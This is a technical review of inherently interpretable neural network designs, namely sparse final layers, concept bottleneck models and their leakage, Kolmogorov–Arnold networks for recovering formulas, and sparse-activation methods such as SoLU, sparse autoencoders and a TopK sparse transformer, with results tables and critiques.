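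2. Fit a new last layer many times, starting with a strong penalty on its weights and gradually weakening it.
3. Choose one of these layers. Wong and colleagues took the sparsest one whose accuracy on held-out data was within 5% of the best.
4. Inspect the few features that each class still uses.

Each fit minimises

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L(Wz_i + b,\; y_i) \;+\; \lambda\Big[(1-\alpha)\,\tfrac{1}{2}\|W\|_2^2 + \alpha\,\|W\|_1\Big],$$

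where $z_i$ holds the deep features of example $i$, $y_i$ is its correct class and $L$ is the prediction error. The term in square brackets is the *elastic net* penalty, which mixes the lasso's L1 penalty ($\alpha = 1$) with the squared penalty of ridge regression ($\alpha = 0$). The squared part helps when two features are nearly identical. The lasso is then almost indifferent between them, whereas the squared penalty is lowest when they share the weight, so the elastic net tends to keep both. With $\alpha = 0.99$, which Wong and colleagues used in their timing tests, this is little more than a tie-breaker.

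The first value of $\lambda$ is just large enough to make every weight zero. It then falls in 100 steps to a thousandth of that value, and each fit starts from the previous solution. The resulting series of layers, from empty to nearly dense, is the *regularization path*. Standard software needed almost 13 hours to compute it for 50,000 small images. Wong and colleagues wrote a program that did the same in 33 minutes on a graphics card, and took about six hours for all of ImageNet.

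### Accuracy with fewer features

For ImageNet, about 20 features per class were enough for an accurate layer. The table also shows results for layers limited to the features with the largest weights, ten per class for images and five for text. The text models are versions of BERT, a language model from Google. Guessing would score 50% on their tasks.

| Task | Dense layer | Dense, top features only | Sparse layer | Sparse, top features only |
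|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | 74.0% | 58.5% | 72.2% | 69.8% |
| Ten kinds of place | 83.3% | 83.6% | 77.4% | 77.4% |
| Positive or negative film reviews | 91.5% | 53.1% | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| Toxic comments | 83.3% | 55.4% | 82.5% | 82.3% |
| Insulting comments | 72.7% | 50.0% | 77.1% | 75.8% |

On the film reviews, the dense layer's top five features alone do barely better than guessing, and the layer still scores 91.3% without them, so listing its most important features isn't enough. The sparse layer's top five features account for all of its accuracy. But in three of the twelve comment classifiers that Wong and colleagues tested, even the sparse layer fell to 50% with only five features.

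### Can people predict the model?

Wong and colleagues also tested whether people could use these features to predict what a model would do. They showed online workers five features that the model uses for an unnamed class, along with the features' weights. Each feature was represented by an artificial image that activates it strongly. The workers then picked which of three photographs they thought the model would give the highest probability of belonging to the class. They were right 63.0% of the time with the sparse layer and 35.6% with the dense one, compared with 33.3% for guessing. With the sparse layer, they were still right 57.3% of the time when the correct photograph showed something from another class, so they were predicting the model's choice and not just recognising the object.

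The sparse and dense layers use the same deep features, so the features themselves were no clearer in the sparse model. Five features probably just covered more of the sparse model's decision. The experimenters drew the five at random from those with substantial weights. The sparse layer used about 39 features per class, whereas a dense layer has up to 2,048 to draw from. The experimenters also used a network trained to resist small manipulations of its input, because such networks have features that are easier to visualise. The sparse version of that network was only 57.7% accurate on ImageNet.

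### Three uses in debugging

The first use is finding *spurious correlations*, where a model relies on something that tends to accompany the right answer but doesn't determine it. Wong and colleagues examined Debiased-BERT, a classifier of toxic comments that its developers had trained not to treat mentions of religions, nationalities or sexual identities as signs of toxicity. In the sparse version, such words made up 43% of those that most strongly activated the features for *non-toxic* comments, so the training had apparently reversed the bias. To check, the researchers added "christianity" to toxic comments that the model had classified correctly, and the model then classified 74.4% of them as non-toxic.

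Making the last layer sparse creates a new model, whose flaws may not exist in the original. In this case, the original had the same flaw. The same comments with the added word fooled the standard Debiased-BERT 62.2% of the time, although the flaw was harder to see from its dense layer.

For images, workers looked at photographs from two classes that share a feature and described what the photographs had in common. They found a pattern about 20% more often for the sparse layer. Some patterns were part of the background, such as chain-link fences for "ballplayer" and water for "snorkel".

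The second use is creating *counterfactual inputs*, which are inputs changed slightly to alter the prediction. When Wong and colleagues pasted fences or water into other photographs, the sparse model classified them as ballplayers or snorkels, respectively. In film reviews, they replaced a word that activates a feature with one that moves the same feature in the opposite direction. Changing "something likable about the marquis" to "something irritating about the marquis" lowered the positive score from 0.73 to 0.34. Such swaps changed the prediction in 73.1% of cases with the sparse layer and 52.2% with the dense one. Replacing a positive word with a negative one should often change the prediction anyway, so the gap between the two layers is more informative than the 73.1%.

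The third use is explaining errors. If a model predicts class $p$ when the correct class is $l$, feature $i$ favours the wrong answer by

$$\gamma_i = (W_{pi} - W_{li})\,z_i.$$

Wong and colleagues report that for more than 30% of the sparse layer's errors on ImageNet, setting the feature with the highest $\gamma_i$ to zero corrects the prediction. In the network they used for a human study, the share was 26% (5,673 images). Workers who didn't know either class thought this feature matched the picture in 70.7% of cases, compared with 16.6% for a randomly chosen feature. Many of these errors therefore come from something people can also see in the picture.

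### Features with names

Users of Wong and colleagues' method have to work out from images or lists of words what each feature means. A *concept bottleneck model* avoids this by adding a layer just before the last one, in which each neuron stands for a named concept such as "a red head". Early versions needed people to label the concepts in thousands of images. Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues automated the process in *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023). They asked the language model GPT-3 for the features that distinguish each class, then used CLIP, a model that matches images with text, to train a neuron for each concept. They then fitted a sparse last layer with Wong and colleagues' program, keeping 25 to 35 weights per class.

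| Dataset | Ordinary features, dense layer | Ordinary features, sparse layer | Named concepts, sparse layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 88.8% | 83.0% | 86.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 70.1% | 58.3% | 65.1% |
| CUB (bird species) | 76.7% | 76.0% | 74.3% |
| Places365 (scenes) | 48.6% | 38.5% | 43.7% |
| ImageNet | 76.1% | 74.4% | 72.0% |

The second and third columns show that making the last layer sparse lowers accuracy by less than two percentage points on CUB and ImageNet, but by about ten on Places365 and twelve on CIFAR-100. The CUB and ImageNet results come from networks already trained on the same classes, whereas the results for the other datasets come from networks trained on something else. A short list of features seems to work best when earlier training has fitted the features to the classes.

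The ImageNet class "orange" shows how such a layer classifies images. Almost all of the model's 4,505 concepts have zero weight for this class. Citrus fruit and the colour orange are among the exceptions. The class "lemon" also uses citrus fruit, along with yellow colours and limes. A concept's contribution to a class's score is its weight times its activation, where the activation is measured relative to its average over the training images. The largest weights in the model are usually between 0.5 and 1. The numbers below are invented but of a similar size.

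| Concept | Activation | Weight for orange | Weight for lemon | Adds to orange | Adds to lemon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citrus fruit | 2.0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| Orange colour | 1.5 | 0.9 | 0 | 1.35 | 0 |
| Yellow colour | 0.5 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Limes | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.25 |
| Total | | | | 2.55 | 1.35 |

The model answers "orange". Citrus fruit adds the same amount to both scores, so the choice depends on the other three concepts. If yellow light swapped the two colour activations, orange would score 1.65 and lemon 2.15. The model would then answer "lemon", an error that a reader can predict from the weights alone.

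Oikarinen and colleagues also corrected errors by hand. When their model misclassified a strainer as a poke bonnet, they lowered the activation of the concept "a hat" from 2.70 to zero, and the prediction became "strainer". In another test, they changed ten weights in the last layer, which corrected 38 predictions and made 17 correct ones wrong. This raised ImageNet accuracy only from 71.98% to 72.02%, but the edits affected just ten of the 1,000 classes. Other errors came from the earlier layers, which produced the wrong concept activations. The researchers describe these layers as mostly a black box.

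### Five features per class

*Take 5* (Norrenbrock, Rudolph and Rosenhahn, 2023) shortened the list further, to an average of five features per class out of 50. On four benchmarks, its models kept 97% to 100% of the accuracy of a model with 2,048 features. According to *Q-SENN* (2023), the method first trains the network with a penalty that discourages features from responding to the same part of an image. It then selects features, takes a layer with five weights per class from the regularization path, and trains the network again with that layer fixed, so that the features adapt to it rather than staying frozen.

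*QPM* (2025) simplifies the last layer further. Each class gets five features, all with a weight of 1, and an optimisation program chooses the features for all classes jointly. The method also works on ImageNet.

Results from the last two years differ on how much accuracy a model loses when it uses only a short list of concepts. *Flexible Concept Bottleneck Model* (2025) compared methods at about 30 concepts per class. The ordinary dense model was the most accurate on every dataset, and its sparse version did poorly. *AnyBottle* (2026) selects a small set of concepts for each task and reports matching the original network's accuracy on most of six datasets, while losing less than two percentage points on the dog breed and skin lesion datasets.

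### Short lists of polysemantic features

A list of five features explains little if each feature stands for several unrelated things. In *MonoQPM*, Norrenbrock, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) found that when they trained QPM on a mixture of bird species and car models, some features responded to both birds and cars. They then grouped the images that activate a feature by which of the network's ReLU neurons were on or off. This separated the birds from the cars perfectly in every mixed feature, for all the network designs they tested.

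The mixture makes such features more likely, so they also tested ordinary datasets, measuring how many classes a model has to list to include the right one at a guaranteed rate. On ImageNet, with an 88% guarantee, splitting the features reduced the lists to 66% of their previous size. The unsplit features had been raising the scores of classes that had little to do with the image.

Using few features in total may even encourage this. With 200 classes, five features per class and 50 features in total, each feature serves 20 classes on average, and it may be hard to find 50 single visual properties that each fit so many classes. Wong and colleagues' layers can draw on 2,048 features, but that gives a reader far more to interpret. Superposition is a separate problem, which *MonoQPM* says this design rules out in the final features.

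### Information hidden in named concepts

Named concepts have a different weakness, known as *leakage*. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) defines it as information that is in the concept scores but not in the concepts' true yes-or-no values, and that a model uses to predict the class. Suppose the score for "yellow" is usually 0.9 for lemons and 0.7 for bananas. Both fruits are yellow, so the true value is the same for both, but the last layer can use the difference in scores to distinguish them. The explanation "because it is yellow" would then be misleading.

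Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, prove that leakage can make concepts with no meaning at all look useful. They consider $k$ "concepts" that are random mixtures of a network's $d$ deep features. If a linear classifier with weights $w$ works on the original features, a dense last layer on the random concepts can imitate it with an expected squared error of at most

$$\lambda_{\max}\Big(1 - \frac{k}{d}\Big)\|w\|_2^2 \quad \text{for } k < d, \qquad \text{and } 0 \text{ for } k \ge d,$$

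where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest eigenvalue of the features' covariance matrix. Once there are as many random mixtures as features, the last layer can undo the mixing. High accuracy is therefore no evidence that the concepts mean what their names say.

Their remedy is to limit the *number of effective concepts* (NEC), the average number of nonzero weights per class in the last layer. They also train the concepts on the output of an object detector, which has to locate each concept in the image. Here are the accuracies with an NEC of 5.

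| Dataset and network | Random concepts | Label-free concepts | VLG-CBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, CLIP | 18.0% | 52.9% | 59.7% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 41.5% | 60.3% | 73.2% |
| CUB, CLIP | 25.4% | 31.4% | 60.4% |
| CUB, ResNet-18 | 68.9% | 53.5% | 75.8% |

Under the limit, random concepts score well below VLG-CBM and also below the label-free concepts in three of the four rows. In the last row, random concepts reach 68.9%, far above the label-free concepts, an exception that Srivastava and colleagues don't discuss. NEC limits how many concepts each class uses, but each bird species can use a different five of the 512 random mixtures. If the network was already trained to tell these species apart, as Oikarinen and colleagues' network was, five well-chosen mixtures could be enough. So a low NEC reduces leakage but doesn't rule it out.

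The limit also has to apply during training. When Srivastava and colleagues kept only the five largest weights per class in label-free models trained without it, 49% of the predictions on CUB changed, compared with 0.12% for VLG-CBM.

Later studies found leakage in VLG-CBM too. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) reports that VLG-CBM avoided leakage on one dataset but had 92% leakage on CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) traces part of the problem to the labels. VLG-CBM's detector checks each training image only for the concepts listed for that image's class. If "red head" is listed for one woodpecker species but not for another, images of the second species don't get that label even when the bird's head is red, so the concept partly encodes the species.

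Some models described in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) limit leakage by rounding each concept score to yes or no before the last layer uses it. In the fruit example, lemons and bananas would then both get a yes for yellow. Measuring the remaining leakage is harder. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compared four types of concept model on two leakage measures. An energy-based model scored close to zero on both because it predicts the class from the image and not from its concepts, so its low scores don't show that its concepts explain its predictions.

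## The case for pruned Kolmogorov–Arnold networks: from network to formula

A sparse last layer leaves the earlier layers unexplained. Kolmogorov–Arnold networks (KANs) aim to make the whole network readable, from inputs to output, by turning it into a formula. In *KAN*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) replaced every weight with a curve. If pruning leaves only a few curves, and a person can recognise each one as a familiar function such as a sine or a square, the network can be written as an equation. They designed the method for scientific problems with a handful of variables.

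### A curve on every connection

In a multilayer perceptron (MLP), the connections are plain numbers and the neurons apply the nonlinear function. In a KAN, the connections are nonlinear and the nodes only add. Node $j$ of the next layer computes

$$x'_j = \sum_i \phi_{j,i}(x_i), \qquad \phi(x) = w_b\,\frac{x}{1+e^{-x}} + w_s\,\mathrm{spline}(x).$$

Each $\phi$ depends on a single variable, so a person can look at its graph. The function combines a fixed base function with a spline, which is a smooth curve made of short polynomial pieces that meet at grid points. Training adjusts the spline and the two factors $w_b$ and $w_s$. A finer grid allows the spline to have more detail.

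The name comes from a theorem by Andrey Kolmogorov and Vladimir Arnold. Any continuous function of $n$ variables on a bounded domain has the form

$$f(x_1, \dots, x_n) = \sum_{q=1}^{2n+1} \Phi_q\Big(\sum_{p=1}^{n} \phi_{q,p}(x_p)\Big),$$

where every $\Phi_q$ and $\phi_{q,p}$ takes one variable. Addition is therefore the only operation that has to combine variables. The product of two positive numbers, for instance, is $\exp(\log x + \log y)$.

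The theorem describes a two-layer KAN, but it doesn't guarantee that training can find the right curves, which may be jagged or even fractal. Splines can't follow such curves in practice. According to Quanta Magazine's *Novel Architecture Makes Neural Networks More Understandable*, Liu's first prototypes had two layers and did poorly on scientific tasks.

Liu and colleagues therefore use more layers, which the theorem doesn't cover. In their example, three layers can compute $\exp(\sin(x_1^2+x_2^2)+\sin(x_3^2+x_4^2))$ with smooth curves (squares, then sines, then an exponential), but two layers may not be able to. They also prove that a KAN with cubic splines can approximate any function that has a smooth representation of this kind. The error shrinks with the fourth power of the number of grid intervals, however many variables there are. They expect most functions in science to have such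 a representation.

### The route to a formula

The main worked example is $f(x,y) = \exp(\sin(\pi x) + y^2)$. The network receives only sample values of $x$, $y$ and $f$. It starts with two inputs, five hidden nodes and one output, which makes 15 curves.

The first step is to train it with a sparsity penalty. A curve has no single weight to penalise, so Liu and colleagues define its L1 as the average absolute value of its output over the $N$ training examples:

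$$|\phi|_1 = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{s=1}^{N} |\phi(x^{(s)})|.$$

They found that penalising L1 wasn't enough and added an entropy term for each layer. If $p_e$ is the share of the layer's total L1 that belongs to curve $e$, the training objective is

$$\text{prediction error} + \lambda \sum_{\text{layers}} \Big(\sum_e |\phi_e|_1 - \sum_e p_e \log p_e\Big).$$

The entropy term matters because one curve of size 2 and four curves of size 0.5 have the same total L1. Their entropies are 0 and 1.39, so the term penalises the four curves more. Without it, the example network ended up with many duplicate curves. With it, four of the five hidden nodes appeared useless after training.

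Pruning then removes these nodes. The program keeps a hidden node only if the largest L1 among its incoming curves and the largest among its outgoing curves both exceed 0.01. In the example, one hidden node and three curves remain. The curve from $x$ looks like a sine, the curve from $y$ like a parabola, and the curve to the output like an exponential.

A user who recognises these shapes can assign the functions by hand, or the program can suggest candidates from a library. To compare a curve with a function $g$, the program fits

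$$\phi(x) \approx c\,g(ax+b) + d,$$

searching a grid of values for $a$ and $b$ and finding $c$ and $d$ by linear regression. It has to allow for shifts because the data don't determine each curve completely. If the sine comes out 0.3 too high and the parabola 0.3 too low, their sum is still correct.

Finally, the chosen functions replace the splines, and training then adjusts only the constants. When the error falls to the limit of the computer's precision, the user knows the formula is right. The program prints $1.0\,e^{1.0y^2 + 1.0\sin(3.14x)}$, which is the original function with $\pi$ rounded.

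The result depends on the settings. Liu and colleagues report that some random initializations can leave more nodes than necessary, and that a network with too coarse a grid may use several curves where one would be enough.

The smallest network isn't always the easiest to understand. Einstein's rule for adding velocities is $(u+v)/(1+uv)$ in suitable units. Liu and colleagues built a five-layer KAN for it by hand, but pruning produced an accurate one with two layers. They explain this with a trick from physics, which is that the inverse hyperbolic tangents of the velocities add. But the trick needs only one hidden node and the pruned network had two, so the network may have been doing something else.

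### Knots

Liu and colleagues tested the method on a problem from knot theory that a team at DeepMind had studied. Mathematicians describe a knot by *invariants*, quantities that stay the same when someone deforms the knot without cutting it. The task is to predict one invariant, the signature, from 17 others. A KAN with about 200 parameters was right 81.6% of the time, while DeepMind's MLP, which had 300,000 parameters, was right 78.0% of the time. This is little evidence for KANs in particular because, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge, another group soon reached 80% with an MLP of 60 parameters.

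The KAN relied mainly on three of the 17 inputs: the real and imaginary parts of the meridional translation ($\mu_r$ and $\mu_i$) and the longitudinal translation ($\lambda$). DeepMind's team had found the same three. Liu and colleagues then trained small KANs on these inputs alone and converted them to formulas.

| Source of the formula | What people chose | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematicians working with DeepMind | The whole formula, $\lambda\mu_r/(\mu_r^2+\mu_i^2)$ | 83.1% |
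| KAN without hidden nodes | Network shape | 62.6% |
| KAN with one hidden node | Network shape | 71.9% |
| KAN with two hidden nodes | Network shape | 84.0% |
| KAN with two hidden nodes | Network shape; formula must be a ratio of polynomials | 82.8% |
| Two KANs, one divided by the other | Network shapes; formula must be a ratio | 77.8% |

The most accurate formula nests exponentials, a sine, a tangent and an arctangent, with more than 20 fitted constants. It fails Lipton's test of simulatability about as badly as a small network does. The fifth row gave a more readable result. Rescaled so that its numerator is the same as the mathematicians', it is roughly

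$$\frac{\lambda\mu_r}{1.27\,\mu_r^2 + 0.74\,\mu_i^2 + 0.65\,\mu_i}.$$

This resembles their formula, but the KAN produced it only after someone had decided to look for a ratio.

In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues trained 200 KANs to tell real knots from fake ones with shuffled invariants, without choosing an invariant to predict. The networks therefore had to learn relations among the invariants. They fell into three groups, each corresponding to a relation that mathematicians already knew. One of these relations was true by definition. Liu and colleagues write that they "have not discovered anything new yet".

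### Electrons in disordered materials

In the physics examples, electrons either spread through a material or stay trapped in one place. Liu and colleagues looked for the *mobility edge*, the boundary between the two cases, in simulated data from models whose exact boundary was known.

In one model the boundary is $\alpha E + 2\lambda - 2 = 0$, where $E$ is the electron's energy and $\alpha$ and $\lambda$ describe the material. The user picked the shape of the network and its final function, saw that nearly all the curves looked straight or parabolic, and restricted the library to those two types. The resulting formula was about 99% accurate. Divided by the coefficient of $\alpha E$, it reads

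$$\alpha E + 2.14\lambda - 2.59 + 0.07E^2 + 0.03E + 0.17\alpha^2 + 0.04\alpha = 0.$$

Liu and colleagues suggest that a user could cross out the small terms and round the rest to get close to the true formula. The network's formula has the two important terms, but its constant would round to 3 instead of 2. The small terms partly make up for the wrong constant, so dropping them would move the boundary.

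Another model has the boundary $E + e^p - \lambda\cosh p = 0$, where $p$ controls how quickly the links between distant sites weaken. Automatic matching gave a long nested formula with 97.1% accuracy. When the user correctly guessed that $p$ enters through a hyperbolic cosine, the formula became shorter and stayed about 97% accurate. It still had five terms and a constant of 2572.45, so someone who didn't already know the boundary would have had trouble recovering it from the formula.

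### Tools for working with KANs

*KAN 2.0* (2024) describes new tools for incorporating more human knowledge, and treats formulas as only one kind of explanation. Knowing which inputs matter, or which of them act separately, may be enough in fields such as biology.

One extension of KANs adds nodes that multiply their inputs. A standard KAN has to compute $xy$ indirectly, for example as $((x+y)^2-(x-y)^2)/4$, and the product is hard to recognise from the resulting curves. With a multiplication node, all the curves for $xy$ are straight lines.

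The new *attribution score* measures a curve's importance better than its L1 norm does. A curve with large outputs has a high L1 norm even if later layers ignore them. The attribution calculation starts with a score of 1 at each output and works backwards, giving each curve part of the score of the node it feeds, based on how much the curve's output varies compared with the node's. For $(x_1^2+x_2^2)^2+(x_3^2+x_4^2)^2$, in which all four variables matter equally, L1 ranked $x_3$ and $x_4$ above the others, whereas the attribution scores were equal.

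A compiler turns a known formula into a KAN, which a scientist can then widen and train on new data. It handled all 120 equations in a collection from Richard Feynman's physics textbooks. In the other direction, a *tree converter* finds groups of variables that act together. If $f = g(x_1) + h(x_2)$, for example, the slope of $f$ in $x_1$ doesn't depend on $x_2$. The converter checks such conditions numerically and draws the groups as a tree. It needs only a function's values and derivatives, so it also works on MLPs. In two simple tests, the converter found the correct tree for both KANs and MLPs after enough training, so this kind of modularity doesn't require a KAN.

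Users can also save a network, try several simplifications and compare the errors. The relativistic mass of an object depends on its speed through $\gamma = 1/\sqrt{1-\beta^2}$, where $\beta$ is the speed as a fraction of the speed of light. From one random initialization, a KAN given both $\beta$ and $\gamma$ as inputs used both. After further training without $\gamma$ the error was $6.5\times10^{-4}$, and without $\beta$ it was $2.0\times10^{-6}$, so $\gamma$ was the better input to keep.

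### Accuracy against ordinary networks

Liu and colleagues also presented KANs as more accurate than MLPs for their size. Yu, Yu and Wang (2024), in *KAN or MLP*, tested this on a wider range of tasks. They compared networks with the same total number of parameters, because a KAN connection needs several parameters to describe its curve (11 with cubic splines on five grid intervals) and an MLP connection needs one.

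| Task | Datasets | Result with equal parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Fitting formulas | 8 | KAN better on 7 |
| Tables of data | 8 | MLP better on 6, KAN on 1, about equal on 1 |
| Images | 8 | MLP better on all |
| Audio | 2 | MLP better on both |
| Text | 2 | MLP better on 1, KAN slightly ahead on 1 |

Splines also take more arithmetic. When both networks had the same computing budget, KANs were better on only two of the eight formulas and worse on one.

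Yu and colleagues then gave the MLPs spline activation functions, and these networks matched or beat KANs on every formula. So KANs' accuracy advantage seems to come from the splines, not from putting them on the connections. The placement may still matter for readability, which Yu and colleagues didn't test. Liu and colleagues found networks with ordinary weights and learned curves on the nodes much harder to interpret than KANs on the same examples.

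Later comparisons are mixed. *Is the Statistical Advantage Worth the Cost?* (2026) reports higher accuracy for KANs on 9 of 12 tabular datasets. In *Kolmogorov Arnold networks (KAN) for aerodynamic prediction* (2026), the best MLP was slightly but consistently better than the best KAN, though the KAN was much smaller and faster to train. Tuning may explain part of the disagreement. In *Neural variational Skyrmions as a topological benchmark* (2026), which used a physics problem where lower energies are better, the KAN's energy was 0.0009 lower than that of an MLP with default settings. The gap shrank to less than 0.0001 when the MLP had a different activation function and a tuned learning rate.

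### Several formulas for one curve

A more serious problem for readability is that several functions can fit the same curve. Between −0.5 and 0.5, $x^2$ and $2 - 2\cos x$ differ by less than 0.006, so a spline trained on that range could be matched to either. At $x = 3$, the first is 9 and the second is about 4. In *KAN 2.0*, a network learned the potential energy of a pendulum, $1-\cos q$ for an angle $q$, and the program's top suggestions for the curve included both the cosine and the square.

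Sovrano, Losavio and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Symbolic Regression for Robustness-Improved Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, argue that matching each curve separately makes the formulas unreliable. Small changes to the random start, the grid or the training can lead to a different function for the same connection. An early mistake also distorts what later curves have to do. They propose choosing each function by its effect on the whole network:

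1. Pick the most important curve that is still a spline.
2. Replace it with a function from the library, train the whole network briefly and record the error.
3. Restore the network and repeat this for every other function in the library.
4. Keep the function with the lowest error and move on to the next curve.

They varied the random start, network width, penalty strength and pruning schedule on problems from the Feynman collection. Their method gave more consistent formulas and reduced the median test error by 99.8% in the best case. However, they had switched off the standard method's preference for simple functions, which they considered arbitrary. Testing functions in the whole network also can't distinguish between two candidates that fit the data equally well. For example, if a pendulum never swings far, a quadratic and a cosine will both predict its motion well.

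Noise makes the choice even harder. In the worked example, the user knew the formula was right because the error fell almost to zero, which can't happen with noisy measurements. *A Survey on Kolmogorov-Arnold Network* (2024) lists a study whose title reports "reduced effectiveness" of KANs on noisy functions. Researchers working with real data need a looser standard. *Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks in Thermoelectric Materials Design* (2025) accepted a function if its fit to the curve passed a set threshold, and deliberately let in approximate forms. Such a formula can summarise a trend, but it is weak evidence of a physical law.

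### Symbolic regression and larger networks

Scientists can also look for a formula with *symbolic regression*, without first training a neural network. These programs build candidate formulas from basic operations and keep those that fit the data best, often using an algorithm modelled on evolution. Liu and colleagues agree that this would be reasonable for their worked example. They prefer KANs because symbolic regression tends to either succeed or fail, with no useful intermediate results, whereas a partly simplified KAN still shows which inputs matter and how. A KAN can also learn a curve that isn't in any function library. They illustrate these advantages with a hypothetical physics student rather than a direct comparison of the two methods.

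*KAN-SR* (2025) uses KANs to guide symbolic regression and reports recovering more formulas on a standard benchmark. The review *Scientific Machine Learning with Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2025) lists uses of KANs in discovering physical laws and solving differential equations.

It is much less clear that the route to a formula would work in a large network. The KANs behind the knot and mobility-edge formulas had three or four inputs. A single layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs would have a million curves. If pruning kept one in a thousand, as in the sparsest transformers of Gao and colleagues, someone would still have to match 1,000 curves to functions. With a library of 20 functions, Sovrano and colleagues' step-by-step method would need 20,000 short training runs for that layer alone. KANs also train about ten times slower than MLPs with the same number of parameters, according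 to Liu and colleagues, though they had made little effort to speed up training.

One suggestion is to replace the MLP layers of transformers with KANs. The inputs would then be residual stream channels instead of quantities such as energy or angle, so readers would still have to work out what the variables mean, even in a short formula.

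## The case for sparse activations instead of sparse weights

Researchers who favour sparse activations want each neuron or feature to be active on few inputs, so that people can work out what it responds to. They don't try to make the weights sparse as well. On any one input, most neurons or features are zero and add nothing to the next layer, however many connections they have, so anyone studying the network can ignore them for that input.

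A language model might have a neuron A with 1,000 inputs that fires on 1% of tokens, and a neuron B with 3 inputs that fires on half of them. In a text of 10,000 tokens, A fires on 100 and B on 5,000. A reader can look at all 100 of A's tokens and may find that each is, say, a unit of time. But A has too many weights to read, and it could fire on other texts for reasons that this sample doesn't reveal.

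The reader can write down B's exact rule, such as "fire if $x_1 + x_2 - x_3$ is above 0.5", and it holds for every text. However, B is active on 5,000 of the 10,000 tokens, and these may share no property that anyone has a word for. The rule also means little unless the reader knows what the three inputs represent.

Sparse weights and sparse activations also differ in how much they leave to read in a whole layer. Suppose 1,000 inputs feed 1,000 neurons, and the inputs are active as often as the neurons.

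| | Neurons like A | Neurons like B |
|---|---|---|
| Connections in the layer | 1,000,000 | 3,000 |
| Active neurons on one token | 10 | 500 |
| Connections between active parts on one token | 100 | about 750 |

Explaining a single prediction requires less reading with neurons like A, unless the explanation must also cover why the other 990 neurons were inactive. But neurons like B require far less reading if the explanation has to cover every input.

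### Softmax linear units

An early attempt to make activations sparser changed the function that a transformer's neurons apply to their sums. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, replaced the usual function with

$$\mathrm{SoLU}(x) = x \cdot \mathrm{softmax}(x),$$

where $x$ holds the sums of all the neurons in a layer, and softmax turns them into positive shares that add up to one. SoLU multiplies each sum by its share, so the neurons compete. In a layer of eight neurons, if one has a sum of 4 and the others have 0, the first keeps 3.55. If four have a sum of 2 and the others have 0, each of the four keeps only 0.44. A network therefore loses much of a signal that it spreads over several neurons.

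In blinded experiments, a larger share of neurons seemed to match a concept people could easily understand, and the models performed about as well as before. But these models apply layer normalization after SoLU, which makes the four activations of 0.44 as strong a pattern as the single 3.55. So the network can still spread features over several neurons using small activations, which someone inspecting the network is unlikely to check.

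*Softmax Linear Units* reports some evidence of this and concludes that SoLU may make some features more readable by "hiding" others. A summary on the forum LessWrong, *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)*, warns that people who look only at the SoLU activations could miss the hidden features and wrongly believe they understand all the features.

### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

Later methods set most activations to exactly zero, which no rescaling can undo. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) do this outside the model, so they work on networks that already exist. An SAE rebuilds a vector of activations $x$ from a large dictionary of directions:

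$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,\mathrm{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}) + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

TopK keeps the $K$ largest numbers and sets the rest to zero. Older versions used an L1 penalty instead. Training brings $\hat{x}$ as close to $x$ as possible. The dictionary often has 8 to 64 times as many directions as $x$ has numbers, so features that overlap in the model can each get their own entry.

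A *transcoder* has the same structure but a different target. It receives the input of an MLP layer and has to predict that layer's output, $y$:

$$\hat{y} = W_{\text{out}}\,\mathrm{TopK}(W_{\text{in}}\,x + b_{\text{in}}) + b_{\text{out}}.$$

An SAE describes the activations at one point in the model, while a transcoder approximates a step of the computation. Neither is exact, so the sparse description leaves out part of the model's behaviour.

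Researchers usually judge the features with an automatic score. One language model describes a feature from the passages that activate it most, and then a language model uses the description to predict which other passages activate the feature. As the title of *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) indicates, these scores don't separate trained networks from random ones, so a good score shows that a feature is easy to describe but not that the model learned anything worth describing.

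### A language model with eight active neurons per layer

It is also possible to build the limit into the model itself. Barez and colleagues list training for sparse features, sparse weights and sparse attention as separate routes to a network that is interpretable by design. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, took the first route with a small model trained on children's stories. It has five layers and 256 residual channels, and each MLP layer computes

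$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = V_{\text{out}}\,\mathrm{TopK}(\mathrm{ReLU}(V_{\text{in}}\,x)).$$

The weights stay dense, so every neuron reads from and writes to all 256 channels. In the main model, each MLP layer has 8,192 neurons, and at most 8 of them are active on each token.

They chose this model from a set of 35, which differed in width (from 256 to 16,384 neurons per layer) and in the number of active neurons (8, 16, 32, 64 or no limit). The prediction error roughly followed the formula

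$$\text{loss} = 1.696 \cdot M^{-0.038} \cdot K^{-0.015},$$

where $M$ is the number of neurons divided by 256. According to this formula, a model that goes from 64 active neurons to 8 needs about 2.3 times as many neurons to make up for it. Going from no limit to 8 costs more. The main model predicts about as well as a dense one with 1,024 neurons per layer, an eighth of its own number. The widest and sparsest model also wasted 22.9% of its neurons, which almost never fired, compared with 3.5% in the main model.

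To measure how readable the neurons were, Korznikov and colleagues scored 100 random neurons from each model. GPT-4o-mini described each neuron, then used the description to predict which of 20 new passages activated it. Guessing would score 0.5.

| Model | Neurons per layer | Limit on active neurons | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse Transformer | 8,192 | 8 | 0.866 |
| Dense, same width | 8,192 | None | 0.667 |
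| Dense, same loss | 1,024 | None | 0.605 |
| Dense, smallest | 256 | None | 0.565 |

Extra width accounts for only a small part of the difference. Korznikov and colleagues also inspected 20 random neurons by hand and found a specific concept for each. For example, one responds to verbs of planning, one to the moral at the end of a story and one to loud noises.

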